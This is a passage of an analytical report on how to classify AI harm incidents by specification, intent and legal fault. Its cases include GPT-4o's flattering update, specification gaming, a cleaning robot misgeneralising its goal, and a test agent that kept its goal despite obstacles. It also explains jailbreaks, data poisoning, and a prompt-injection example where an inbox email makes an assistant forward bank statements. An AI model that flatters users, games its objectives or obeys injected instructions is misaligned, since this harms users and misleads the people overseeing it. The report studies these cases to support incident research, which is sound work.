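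The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The tests that could block a launch on safety grounds dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no test before deployment measured sycophancy. A process designed with misuse in mind was therefore unlikely to catch a side effect. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

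The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time to see which mattered. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats the case as a sign of how little anyone yet understands about how such training choices lead to bad behaviour. OpenAI also gives no figure for people harmed, so readers can't tell from its account alone whether this was an incident or a hazard.

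### One system, two labels

Reward signals and documents can both count as a specification, and in GPT-4o's case they conflicted. The model's sycophancy was consistent with its reward signals, so by that standard any harm was a side effect, but it was a malfunction under the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

Many learned systems have no written specification beyond their training objective. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired, and it learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool. The bias was a malfunction if the tool was specified to pick out strong candidates, but a side effect if it was specified to favour people who resembled earlier hires, because the tool then met its specification.

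A critic could fairly object that the distinction between malfunctions and side effects fails here, because anyone who dislikes one label can get the other by choosing a different specification. A developer who never wrote a specification down can choose one after the harm has occurred.

Despite this objection, an investigator can still ask what would happen if the system became better at its training objective. A better version of Amazon's tool would imitate the company's past hiring more exactly, including its bias, so Amazon would have to change the goal. Raji and colleagues mention face recognition that fails on darker-skinned women. If its training objective is to identify everyone correctly, a version that came closer to that objective would make fewer of these errors, so the developer should repair the system. Both products are biased but need different remedies, and an investigator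 can tell which remedy applies without first deciding which document counts as the specification.

Ezell and colleagues reach a similar position in their framework for investigating incidents. They note that a reward function is part of a system but also encodes a goal that comes from the task, so a fault in it can belong to either category. They advise using whichever category most helps to identify a fix, or both. This works well for engineers but less well for a regulator who attaches different duties to the two categories, because the parties would then have a reason to argue about the category even when they agreed about the fix.

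A system that is good at the wrong thing can also mislead a developer about what needs repair. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. In those cases the specified goal needs changing. But DeepMind (2022) describes "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal even though its developers trained it with a correct specification. For example, a cleaning robot might be rewarded only for removing rubbish. If all the loose objects in its training rooms were rubbish, it might learn to remove loose objects, and in a real home it would efficiently throw away a child's toys. Because the reward was correct, this is a malfunction, however capable the robot looks. The developer should keep the reward and train the robot in rooms with toys on the floor.

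### When the developer finds out

OpenAI did not intend the flattery when it launched the update on Thursday, and by Sunday it knew about the problem. If it had left the update running because users liked it, the model would have answered the same way on Monday as on Friday, but it would have been odd to keep calling the effects unintended.

"Unintended" can mean that nobody wanted the harm or that nobody expected it. Once the company discovers the harm, it is no longer unexpected, but it can still be unwanted. Under the earlier test, a harm is a side effect if the deployer could still achieve its aim without it, and this does not change when the company learns of the harm. It seems best to keep the label "side effect", which describes how the harm came about, and to record separately when the people in charge learned of it and what they did next. The law has its own terms for what they knew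 and did, such as "knowledge" and "recklessness".

It can be hard to say when a developer discovered a problem. Some of OpenAI's testers felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but that was much less than knowing it would encourage people's anger. The same difficulty arises with malfunctions. Waymo knew from April that its cars could enter construction zones, and it restricted freeway driving, changed the software and resumed. Whether the November entries were foreseeable depends on how much confidence the June repair deserved.

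Relying on what a company knew also perversely favors companies that never survey their users, since they can keep saying they had no idea. The British government began cancelling visas when it had neither the expertise to validate the voice recognition results nor an expert opinion on them. An investigator should therefore ask what the people in charge could easily have found out, as well as what they knew.

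A side effect becomes harm as deployed when the deployer comes to depend on it. If the company behind the feed discovered that lonely people scroll more and began trying to keep them lonely, removing the loneliness would defeat the company's purpose. Outsiders may find this change hard to see. Raji and colleagues cite an automated welfare system in Indiana that the governor continued even though it led to a 54% increase in denied applications. Officials may have knowingly tolerated the denials, or they may have kept the system because of them, in which case the denials were harm as deployed.

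## Harm from systems that work as their deployers intended

Harm as deployed occurs when a system hurts people by doing the job its deployer gave it. It is neither misuse nor an accident. The harm can be the deployer's purpose, a means the deployer accepts and relies on to achieve something else, or a side effect the deployer knows about and accepts but does not need.

Suppose a landlord uses an AI system to phone tenants throughout the night. If the landlord wants the tenants to suffer, the harm is the purpose. If the landlord wants them to move out so that the rent can go up, their misery is the means. If the landlord only wants to collect late rent but knows that the calls wake the tenants' children, the lost sleep is a known side effect. The software and the calls could be identical in all three cases.

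An accepted cost is a side effect that the deployer knows about and has decided to tolerate, so both labels can apply to the same harm.

### Apps that sell the harm

Nudification apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic naked image. According to Euronews (2026), they analyse the contours of the body and use an image generator to replace it with a synthetic naked one. The process takes seconds and needs only a single photo from social media. People have downloaded apps for making deepfake pornography more than 705 million times. Downloads are a measure of demand, not of the number of victims, since some people may never use the app and others may use it on everyone in their school year.

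In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, a member of the Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's ban on these apps, says they have "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, mostly women. This may overstate what everyone involved wants, since the companies presumably want money and some users may be more curious than cruel. But the harm can be the purpose even if nobody wants to humiliate anyone, because the product itself is a sexual image of someone who has not agreed to it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the ban, treats such images as a form of sexual violence and abuse.

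Earlier EU law dealt mainly with the spread of the images. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), a campaign group's briefing supporting the ban, gives the example of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Tech Policy Press points out that standalone nudification apps may fall outside that law.

The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not supply a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems with other purposes, such as general-purpose chatbots, if they foreseeably and reproducibly produce this material and lack adequate safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order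 to make this material. Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The ban excludes cartoonish or physically impossible images, so an app that works badly enough to produce them could fall outside it. The ban also doesn't seem to cover a teenager who uploads a classmate's photo, because the AI Act does not count private individuals as deployers. Criminal law may still apply to the teenager, but the AI Act targets the company behind the app.

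### Surveillance as a means

A Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric registry.

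A language model in the platform writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number the service chooses. Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records, and this component originally had a warrant requirement, but the operator had it removed. The control now defaults to off, and the platform keeps the data indefinitely. The removal is the best evidence of intent in the case. A missing warrant check might be an oversight, but an operator who asks for one to be removed presumably knows what it is there to prevent.

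The service probably wants to monitor 25 million SIM cards to find particular people, not for its own sake. Anthropic notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and civil-society members. Interception without a court order is a means of finding the people the service wants rather than a side effect, because the platform would have little to put in its dossiers without it. Means and purpose are harder to separate. If the service wanted people to feel watched so that they would keep quiet, the surveillance would be much closer to a purpose.

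Anthropic could see how the consultant built the platform, but it gives no example of the service detaining anyone because of it. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports Anthropic's findings and so does not independently confirm them. The case for harm therefore rests mostly on the interception itself, which violates people's privacy even if it leads to no arrests.

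Anthropic calls the case misuse because its policy prohibits non-consensual surveillance, and the company banned the consultant's account. The ban stopped the consultant from designing more of the platform with Claude, but the finished parts still work because the intelligence service runs Lakana 360 on its own premises, using local models.

### Robodebt's accepted costs

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, which ran from 2015 to 2019. Its central method, income averaging, is so simple that few engineers would call it AI, but the scheme is useful here because there is an unusually full record of what the deployer did while an automated system was harming people. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard from 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian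 Times' *Report* (2023).

Income averaging took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned. The student truthfully reports no income and receives the full A$600. Averaging turns the A$26,000 earned into A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced the benefit to A$100. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights. Its arithmetic is correct, but it demands A$6,500 that the student does not owe.

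Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Not all of them paid, but The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

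The false debts look like a side effect that officials accepted, because the stated aim was to recover real overpayments and officials could have pursued it without them. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government kept averaging until November 2019, while a tribunal repeatedly rejected the practice in individual cases. Anthony Albanese's statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the inquiry's finding that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

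The scheme was also meant to save money, which complicates classifying the false debts as an "accepted cost". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces parts of the inquiry's report, gives an expected saving of A$1.7 billion over five years for the budget package. If the government could reach that figure only by collecting money that people didn't owe, the false debts were a means of saving money. Officials also can't accept a harm they haven't noticed. Schneider reports the inquiry's finding that the scheme was known from the start to be inconsistent with social security law, but this doesn't necessarily mean that everyone in charge knew. The inquiry also found remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, which sounds more like indifference than acceptance. "Accepted cost" is easiest to defend for the three years after the criticism became widespread.

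Robodebt failed as a policy even though its software worked as designed. Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost at A$971 million across government agencies. The government also agreed in 2020 to settle for A$1.2 billion. Only A$112 million of that was compensation, so most of it went toward undoing the debts.

### Whose purpose is the reference point

Anthropic calls Lakana 360 misuse because it judges the use of Claude by its own policy. The Malian service would presumably call the platform a success if it did what the service wanted, so both descriptions can be accurate. The other cases also look different depending on whose purpose an investigator uses as the standard.

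| Whose purpose | Nudification app | Lakana 360 | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The product works | Misuse of Claude, for Anthropic; the product works, for the consultant | The software works |
| Deployer | The product works | Success | Success, until the court case |
| State | Prohibited practice in the EU | Intelligence work that avoids the rule on court orders | Official policy, then unlawful |
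| Person harmed | Sexual abuse | Spying, if the person ever finds out | Apparently a mistake |

The person harmed may be least able to classify the harm correctly. Someone who receives a demand for money they don't owe will naturally assume that the system has malfunctioned, and may spend months trying to correct something that the department that sent it doesn't consider an error.

Different parts of a state can also have conflicting aims. In Mali, one part of the state wanted the platform, while another had made the law that the platform was built to get around. For harm as deployed, the relevant purpose is always the deployer's, but an investigator has to say which system the label applies to, so Claude and Lakana 360 need separate entries.

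### Does it need a category of its own?

The best argument for putting these harms in a separate category is that the usual remedies, blocking a user or repairing the system, do not address them. Blocking the consultant left Lakana 360 running. Repairing a nudification app would make its images more convincing, and Robodebt's software had no bug to fix.

A separate category also makes it harder for deployers to blame the machine. Field discusses Robodebt under the heading "The failure of machines", but the important failures were human. According to SBS, a later investigation found that two former department heads and ten other public servants had breached their code of conduct.

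The term "malicious use" fits only some of these cases. It suits nudification apps, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it for state surveillance, but it doesn't suit Robodebt, whose officials may not have wished anyone ill. If "malicious" and "accidental" were the only categories, Robodebt would probably count as an accident, even though the government kept it going for years after the warnings.

A more serious objection is that the category depends on a moral judgment. Mali's government might argue that Lakana 360 protects its citizens, and that anyone who records it as a harm has already taken sides. Part of the answer is that a harm can be justified. A speeding fine harms the driver, even one who deserves it. But a database of harms shouldn't include every deserved fine, so its editors have to decide which harms to include. When the harm is a violation of rights, that decision requires a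 legal or moral standard. The objection is therefore partly right, and the editors should state their standard, such as Mali's own rule on court orders. Deliberate misuse has the same problem, since its definition includes wrongs as well as harms.

The definition of an incident has no exception for lawful acts, although critics can also object that a lawful policy is not an incident. Governments often make lawful decisions that hurt some people, such as closing a hospital, and voters and courts exist to deal with them. Critics can argue that the term would stop being useful if it covered every such decision that involved software. However, people may not know whether a policy is lawful until long after it has hurt someone. Robodebt had been running for about four years when the Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019. Database editors who waited for the ruling would have missed most of the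 harm while it was happening. It seems better to record the harm at once and keep the policy's legal status in a separate field, which editors can update.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. A policy is not a single event with a date, so counting it is as hard as counting a fraud with thousands of victims.

### Bans that do not depend on a malfunction

The EU AI Act avoids some of these difficulties by banning particular practices, whether or not the system works. Its *Prohibited AI Practices* chapter, which now includes the nudification ban, also covers social scoring, meaning rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A city that refused people housing because a model had correctly identified them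 as rude to bus drivers could not use the model's accuracy as a defence. The Act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

Intent matters more for some of the bans than for others. The Act prohibits systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting their behaviour, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A company can therefore break this rule through side effects, without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour. A deployer of an image generator, by contrast, breaks the nudification ban only if it has the prohibited purpose.

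A list of prohibited practices covers only the harms that legislators put on it, and only where their law applies. Lakana 360 appears to fall outside the EU's AI Act because the Act covers providers that supply the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so a European intelligence service could build a similar platform without violating the Act, although other laws might prohibit it.

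A scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act too. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and dividing a yearly income by 26 involves no inference. The Royal Commission recommended measures that do not depend on whether a system counts as AI. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that departments publish their algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law. If that statement had been required in 2015, an honest answer should have revealed Robodebt's legal problem before anyone received a debt notice.

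## Legal mental states as a way to grade intent

A database with a yes-or-no field for intent has no good way to record Robodebt, or the warehouse owner who expects injuries without wanting them. It would have to group them with either fraud or software failures that nobody could have predicted. Criminal lawyers grade such cases by what a person wanted, knew or should have known.

### Four grades of fault, and liability without fault

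The *Model Penal Code* is a template that the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote for US criminal statutes. It has four grades of fault. The table defines each as it applies to a harmful result.

| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow |
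| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the result, which is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but fails to notice it, which is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take in that situation |

Strict liability requires none of these mental states. The Code calls it "absolute liability" and mostly limits it to minor offences and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. It is more common in civil law, where a company may have to pay for the damage from an unusually dangerous activity no matter how careful it was.

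Proving a higher grade also proves the grades below it, so a prosecutor who has to show recklessness can do so by showing knowledge. The grades also apply separately to each part of an offence, such as the conduct and its result. For example, a company can purposely keep people on its app while being only reckless about their health.

"Intentional" has more than one legal meaning. In the Code, it means only "purposely". But in tort law, which covers civil claims for injury, people also intend a harm if they know it is substantially certain to result, as Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent*. A database that uses the legal term therefore has to state which meaning it follows.

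### One chatbot, five companies

Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot, and it tells a user with an eating disorder that she is strong for skipping meals. Six weeks later she is in hospital. The software, the messages and the illness are the same in all five versions of this case.

**Purpose.** The company's owner wants users to starve themselves and has trained the chatbot to encourage it.

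The owner acts with **knowledge** if they want only subscriptions but release the chatbot while practically certain that it will make some users dangerously ill, as it did in a trial.

**Recklessness.** A tester reports that the chatbot praised a skipped meal. The owner realises the chatbot could make someone seriously ill, but launches it without investigating because a delay would cost money.

The company is **negligent** if nobody there thinks about eating disorders when a reasonable company would have, since people tell these apps about their health. The Code requires a gross oversight, whereas a civil court would normally ask only whether the company took reasonable care.

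**Strict liability.** The company consulted doctors, tested the chatbot on thousands of conversations about food and found nothing wrong. None of the four grades applies, but the company still has to pay if the law imposes strict liability. That is a rule about who pays, not a state of mind, so the entry in an incident record would be "no fault found".

A coder filling in a yes-or-no field would record the first company as "yes" and the last three as "no". The second could be either, depending on how the coder defines intent.

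Whether a company acts recklessly or knowingly also depends on how many users it has. Suppose the chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, and each user's risk is independent of the others'. With 1,000 users, the chance that at least one is seriously harmed is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. With 50,000 users, it is over 99%. The risk to each user is the same, but a company with many users can be practically certain that someone will be harmed. Carmakers are just as certain that some of their customers will die in crashes, yet few people would consider them as culpable as the owner who ignored the trial. A record of what a company knew should therefore state whether it expected harm to a particular person or to someone among all its users, and what it did to reduce the risk.

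Legislators have chosen different grades of intent for real chatbots. Since January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* has banned developing or deploying AI in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" physical self-harm. The ban applies to both developers and deployers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. If starving oneself counts as self-harm, the ban clearly covers the first company but perhaps none of the others.

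The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, has a lower threshold. The text before the Senate Judiciary Committee would make it an offence to offer the public a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard" for the fact that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The committee passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. If the same threshold applied to eating disorders, it would cover the first three companies. K-12 Dive reports that Washington State requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop AI companions from producing sexually explicit content for minors or drawing them into prolonged emotional relationships. A duty of that kind could also cover the fourth company, because it depends on what a company did, regardless of what anyone there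 was thinking.

### Intending a harm and foreseeing it

The two owners release the same chatbot and cause the same illness, but one wants users to starve and the other only expects them to. Philosophers have long argued about whether this difference in intent matters morally. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to justify killing an attacker in self-defence. In a standard modern example, one pilot bombs civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while another bombs a military target and expects just as many civilians to die. Many people believe only the second pilot acts permissibly.

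A company could not excuse a harm just by showing that it didn't intend it. Under the traditional version of the doctrine of double effect, the act must be good or at least neutral in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that plausible versions also require people to minimise the harm. It notes that a doctor could not justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that the aim was only to relieve pain. The owner who ignored the trial fails the last two requirements, because subscription income is not a serious enough reason to put people in hospital and the owner could have stopped the chatbot from praising skipped meals.

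It can also be hard to tell a means from a side effect. Suppose a company wants people to talk to its chatbot until four in the morning but insists that it doesn't want them to lose sleep. The late conversation and the lost sleep are so close that the company can hardly intend one without the other. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have not agreed on a solution. The problem also limits the test of whether a deployer could achieve its aim without the harm, because people may disagree about the answer in such cases.

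Even so, the distinction between wanting a harm and only foreseeing it is useful for prevention. If a regulator blocks the chatbot's messages about meals, an owner who wants users to starve will look for another way to encourage it, while an owner who only foresaw the illness has no reason to.

### Why people call bad side effects intentional

In ordinary speech, whether people call a side effect intentional seems to depend partly on whether it is bad. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park, who each read one of two randomly assigned stories. In one story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme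 goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is nearly identical, except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had caused it intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped the environment intentionally.

A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had done so intentionally, compared with 30% when it moved them out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise. The more blame or praise people gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.

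These were small groups of people who happened to be in a park, but the finding has held up. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) put a German version of the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. The gap was even wider, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and only 7.5% calling the help intentional. Researchers still disagree about whether people are making a mistake. People may be comparing the chairman with a decent person, who would be reluctant to harm the environment, so his indifference seems worse when he harms it.

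Under the Code, the chairman's grade is knowledge in both stories, because he is aware of what will happen but it isn't his object. Incident databases consist almost entirely of bad effects, so coders who rely on ordinary usage will tend to mark a known side effect as intentional, while coders who follow the Code will not. Two databases could then report different shares of intentional harm from the same events. Coders might also be readier to call a harm intentional when they dislike the company.

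Knobe didn't test trained coders with written definitions, who may do better. But it seems safer to ask coders whether a company wanted the harm, and separately whether it knew about it, than to ask whether it acted intentionally. Coders would still have to make some moral judgments, since choosing "recklessness" means deciding that a risk was unjustifiable.

### When the system has no intentions

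The grades describe people, but an AI system can do something that no person wanted or expected. Bathaee (2018) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that laws requiring intent may fail in such cases. Courts usually infer intent from evidence such as emails, testimony and the design of a program. In one US case, the trader Michael Coscia was convicted of spoofing, which means placing orders and withdrawing them to move a price. The conviction depended on his programmer's testimony that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy".

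A system that learns its own strategy contains no such instruction for a court to find. Bathaee imagines a trading system whose creator tells it only to make a profit and gives it access to a Twitter account. It learns to repost news before and after its trades, and to place orders and quickly withdraw some of them. A share price crashes, the system makes money and investors sue. The creator can truthfully deny intending to manipulate the price. Nobody can tell how the system reaches its decisions, so the investors cannot even show that manipulation was part of its strategy. The laws with the heaviest penalties often require intent, and Bathaee worries that the most harmful conduct could escape them if an AI system carried it out.

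Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. The usual tests of intent would apply when people supervise a system they can understand. If they supervise one they can't understand, their decision to rely on it would be evidence about their state of mind. For an unsupervised but understandable system, courts would ask whether its creator or user had been negligent. For a system that is both unsupervised and opaque, the creator or user would bear the risk, even of effects they could not foresee.

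Bathaee rejects strict liability as a general rule, arguing that developers who can't predict a harm can't take precautions or buy suitable insurance, and that small companies might stay out of the market. But Bathaee's own proposal makes creators and users broadly liable for autonomous systems in dangerous settings, such as medical procedures, and Bathaee accepts that this is equivalent to strict liability.

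Other writers think opacity gives developers too easy an excuse. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that calling AI "unpredictable" can mislead people assessing liability law, and that the main difficulty is tracing a harm back through the conduct of many people. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, rejects the defence that a harm was unforeseeable because the exact path to it was novel or obscure. That seems right for the companion chatbot. A company can foresee that a system trained to please people may agree with them about skipping meals, even if the company can't predict the exact words.

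In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose using objective standards, which don't depend on what anyone actually thought, instead of looking for intentions in the AI system. They compare an AI program to a legal agent, someone who acts on another's behalf, except that the program has no intentions and creates risks of harm. Courts could treat the program as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether the people who design, maintain and use it behaved reasonably.

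Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why courts consider people's mental states. In the US, someone who publishes a damaging falsehood about a public figure is liable only if they knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without this protection, people might keep quiet for fear of being sued. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so it has no claim to the same protection. They add that people should not generally be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. If a language model invented a list of crimes and attributed them to someone, courts would ask whether its designers had been negligent in training, testing and filtering it.

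Although a chatbot can't be frightened into silence, a developer who fears a lawsuit over every false sentence might block all questions about politicians. Ayres and Balkin believe that a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid chilling useful innovation, but that will depend on how much care the courts demand.

Gervais and Nay think people who deny that AI has intentions underestimate how often courts already attribute intent to entities without minds, such as corporations. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, but they would still hold people responsible for it. In practice, then, they are closer to Ayres and Balkin than their view of AI intent suggests.

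They differ more in how much they expect companies to know. In 50 trials, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a server and obstructed it with missing software, permission errors and corrupted files. The agent often changed its methods but never its goal. They argue that as such evidence accumulates, companies that deploy agents in high-risk settings will find it harder to deny that they knew the risk, and courts may increasingly judge them for recklessness. But recklessness requires that a company actually knew the risk, and published evidence shows only that it could have known. Gervais and Nay try to solve this problem with wilful blindness, under which courts treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it. A company that refuses to test its agent because it fears the results would then have no legal advantage over one that tested it. This approach judges the company's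 state of mind and leaves open whether researchers can usefully define intent for a machine.

### Grading intent in incident records

An incident database could replace a yes-or-no field for intent with the options "wanted", "knew", "suspected", "should have known", "no fault found" and "unknown". But evidence of what people were thinking is rarely public, and coders work mostly from news reports, so many entries would have to be "unknown".

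Courts seldom have direct evidence of intent either. Gervais and Nay note that courts ordinarily infer it from the circumstances. Coders can sometimes do the same, for example from the removal of the warrant requirement in Mali's surveillance platform. They can also record the lowest grade that the evidence supports, such as "at least suspected", and raise it if a court case or inquiry reveals more.

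Grading intent this way would make candid companies look worse than secretive ones. OpenAI disclosed that some testers had felt uneasy about GPT-4o before the sycophantic update, which someone grading the incident might count as a warning. A company that kept such doubts to itself would get a grade of "unknown". Researchers should therefore not use the grades to rank companies.

Knowledge may also be split among a company's employees. Suppose one employee knows that the chatbot praises skipped meals, another knows that thousands of its users have eating disorders, and neither talks to the manager who approves the launch. Gervais and Nay explain that courts can add together what several employees knew, or attribute one employee's state of mind to the whole company, and they call this an explicit legal fiction. A coder who followed the courts might enter "knew", although nobody at the company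 had understood the danger. "Should have known" seems more accurate, because the company failed to bring the facts together. Recording who knew what and when, with separate grades for the developer and the deployer, would be better still.

Readers who see "reckless" beside a company's name may also assume that a court has found the company reckless. Everyday words such as "suspected" help a little, but "should have known" is still an accusation. Each grade therefore needs a source and a status, such as alleged, admitted or found by a court. The three people accused of impersonating executives would be listed as "wanted (alleged)". The status should be part of the grade itself, because researchers who download only the grade column of a database will not see a status stored in another column.

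## Jailbreaks and attacks by third parties

When an attacker exploits a weakness in an AI system, the attacker wants the harm, while the developer may have known about the weakness, overlooked it or done nothing wrong. A database that allows only one label per case has to leave out either the attacker or the weakness.

### Three kinds of attack

In a jailbreak, the user gets around the system's safeguards, and the harm usually falls on someone else, such as the target of a fraud the system then helps plan.

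In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into material that the system will read, and the system follows them as if they were legitimate. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise her inbox. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward her bank statements to a stranger, and the assistant obeys. The user is the victim in this case, and the attacker may never have used the assistant. Some writers use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include instructions that users type in themselves, so anyone counting these attacks has to say which meaning applies.

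Data poisoning means tampering with a system's training data. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) describes it as a way to degrade a model's performance. The tampering may happen months before anyone notices the harm.

| Attack | Who acts | On what | Usual victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The system's refusals | Other people |
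| Prompt injection | A third party | Material the system reads while working | The user or the deployer |
| Data poisoning | A third party or a user | Material the system learns from | Anyone who relies on the system later |

### Tay and the Instagram takeovers

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft removed it within 24 hours. Users had exploited the way it learned, so this was roughly a case of data poisoning.

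The second case began around 17 April 2026, when hackers started using Meta's AI support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts. Whittaker (2026) explains in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that they asked the chatbot to send a verification code to their own email address, and it did. They could then reset the owner's password, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. They took over accounts including those of the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora. Some accounts were put up for sale or displayed pro-Iranian messages. Meta found the problem on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day. Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*.

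This attack resembles a jailbreak in that the hackers dealt with the chatbot directly, but they hardly had to trick it. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the incident to a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the address matched the one on the account.

Each harm required both an attacker and a weakness. If Meta's system had checked the address, the hackers would have got nothing. The missing check might have done little damage without the hackers, since an honest owner who had lost access to an old address would have got back in. Meta notes that the real owners may have accessed some of the accounts it counted, so its figures are an upper bound.

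Microsoft pointed out that XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it ran in China, had never faced the kind of abuse that Tay did. This rough comparison suggests that the attackers were necessary for Tay's failure, although XiaoIce also had a different audience.

Something can be necessary for the harm without being to blame for it. The takeovers also depended on owners not having turned on two-factor authentication, but few people would call those owners wrongdoers. The test identifies mixed incidents but doesn't show how to divide responsibility for them.

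### Three ways to classify an attack

One method classifies an attack by the last deliberate act before the harm. The hackers chose to reset the passwords and the Twitter users chose to bait Tay, so both cases count as deliberate misuse. The method is simple, but it makes every successful attack look like misuse, however poor the security was. It also fails for prompt injection. In the inbox example, the last deliberate act was the woman's request for a summary. The method therefore has to use the last deliberate *wrongful* act, which means deciding who did wrong before classifying the case.

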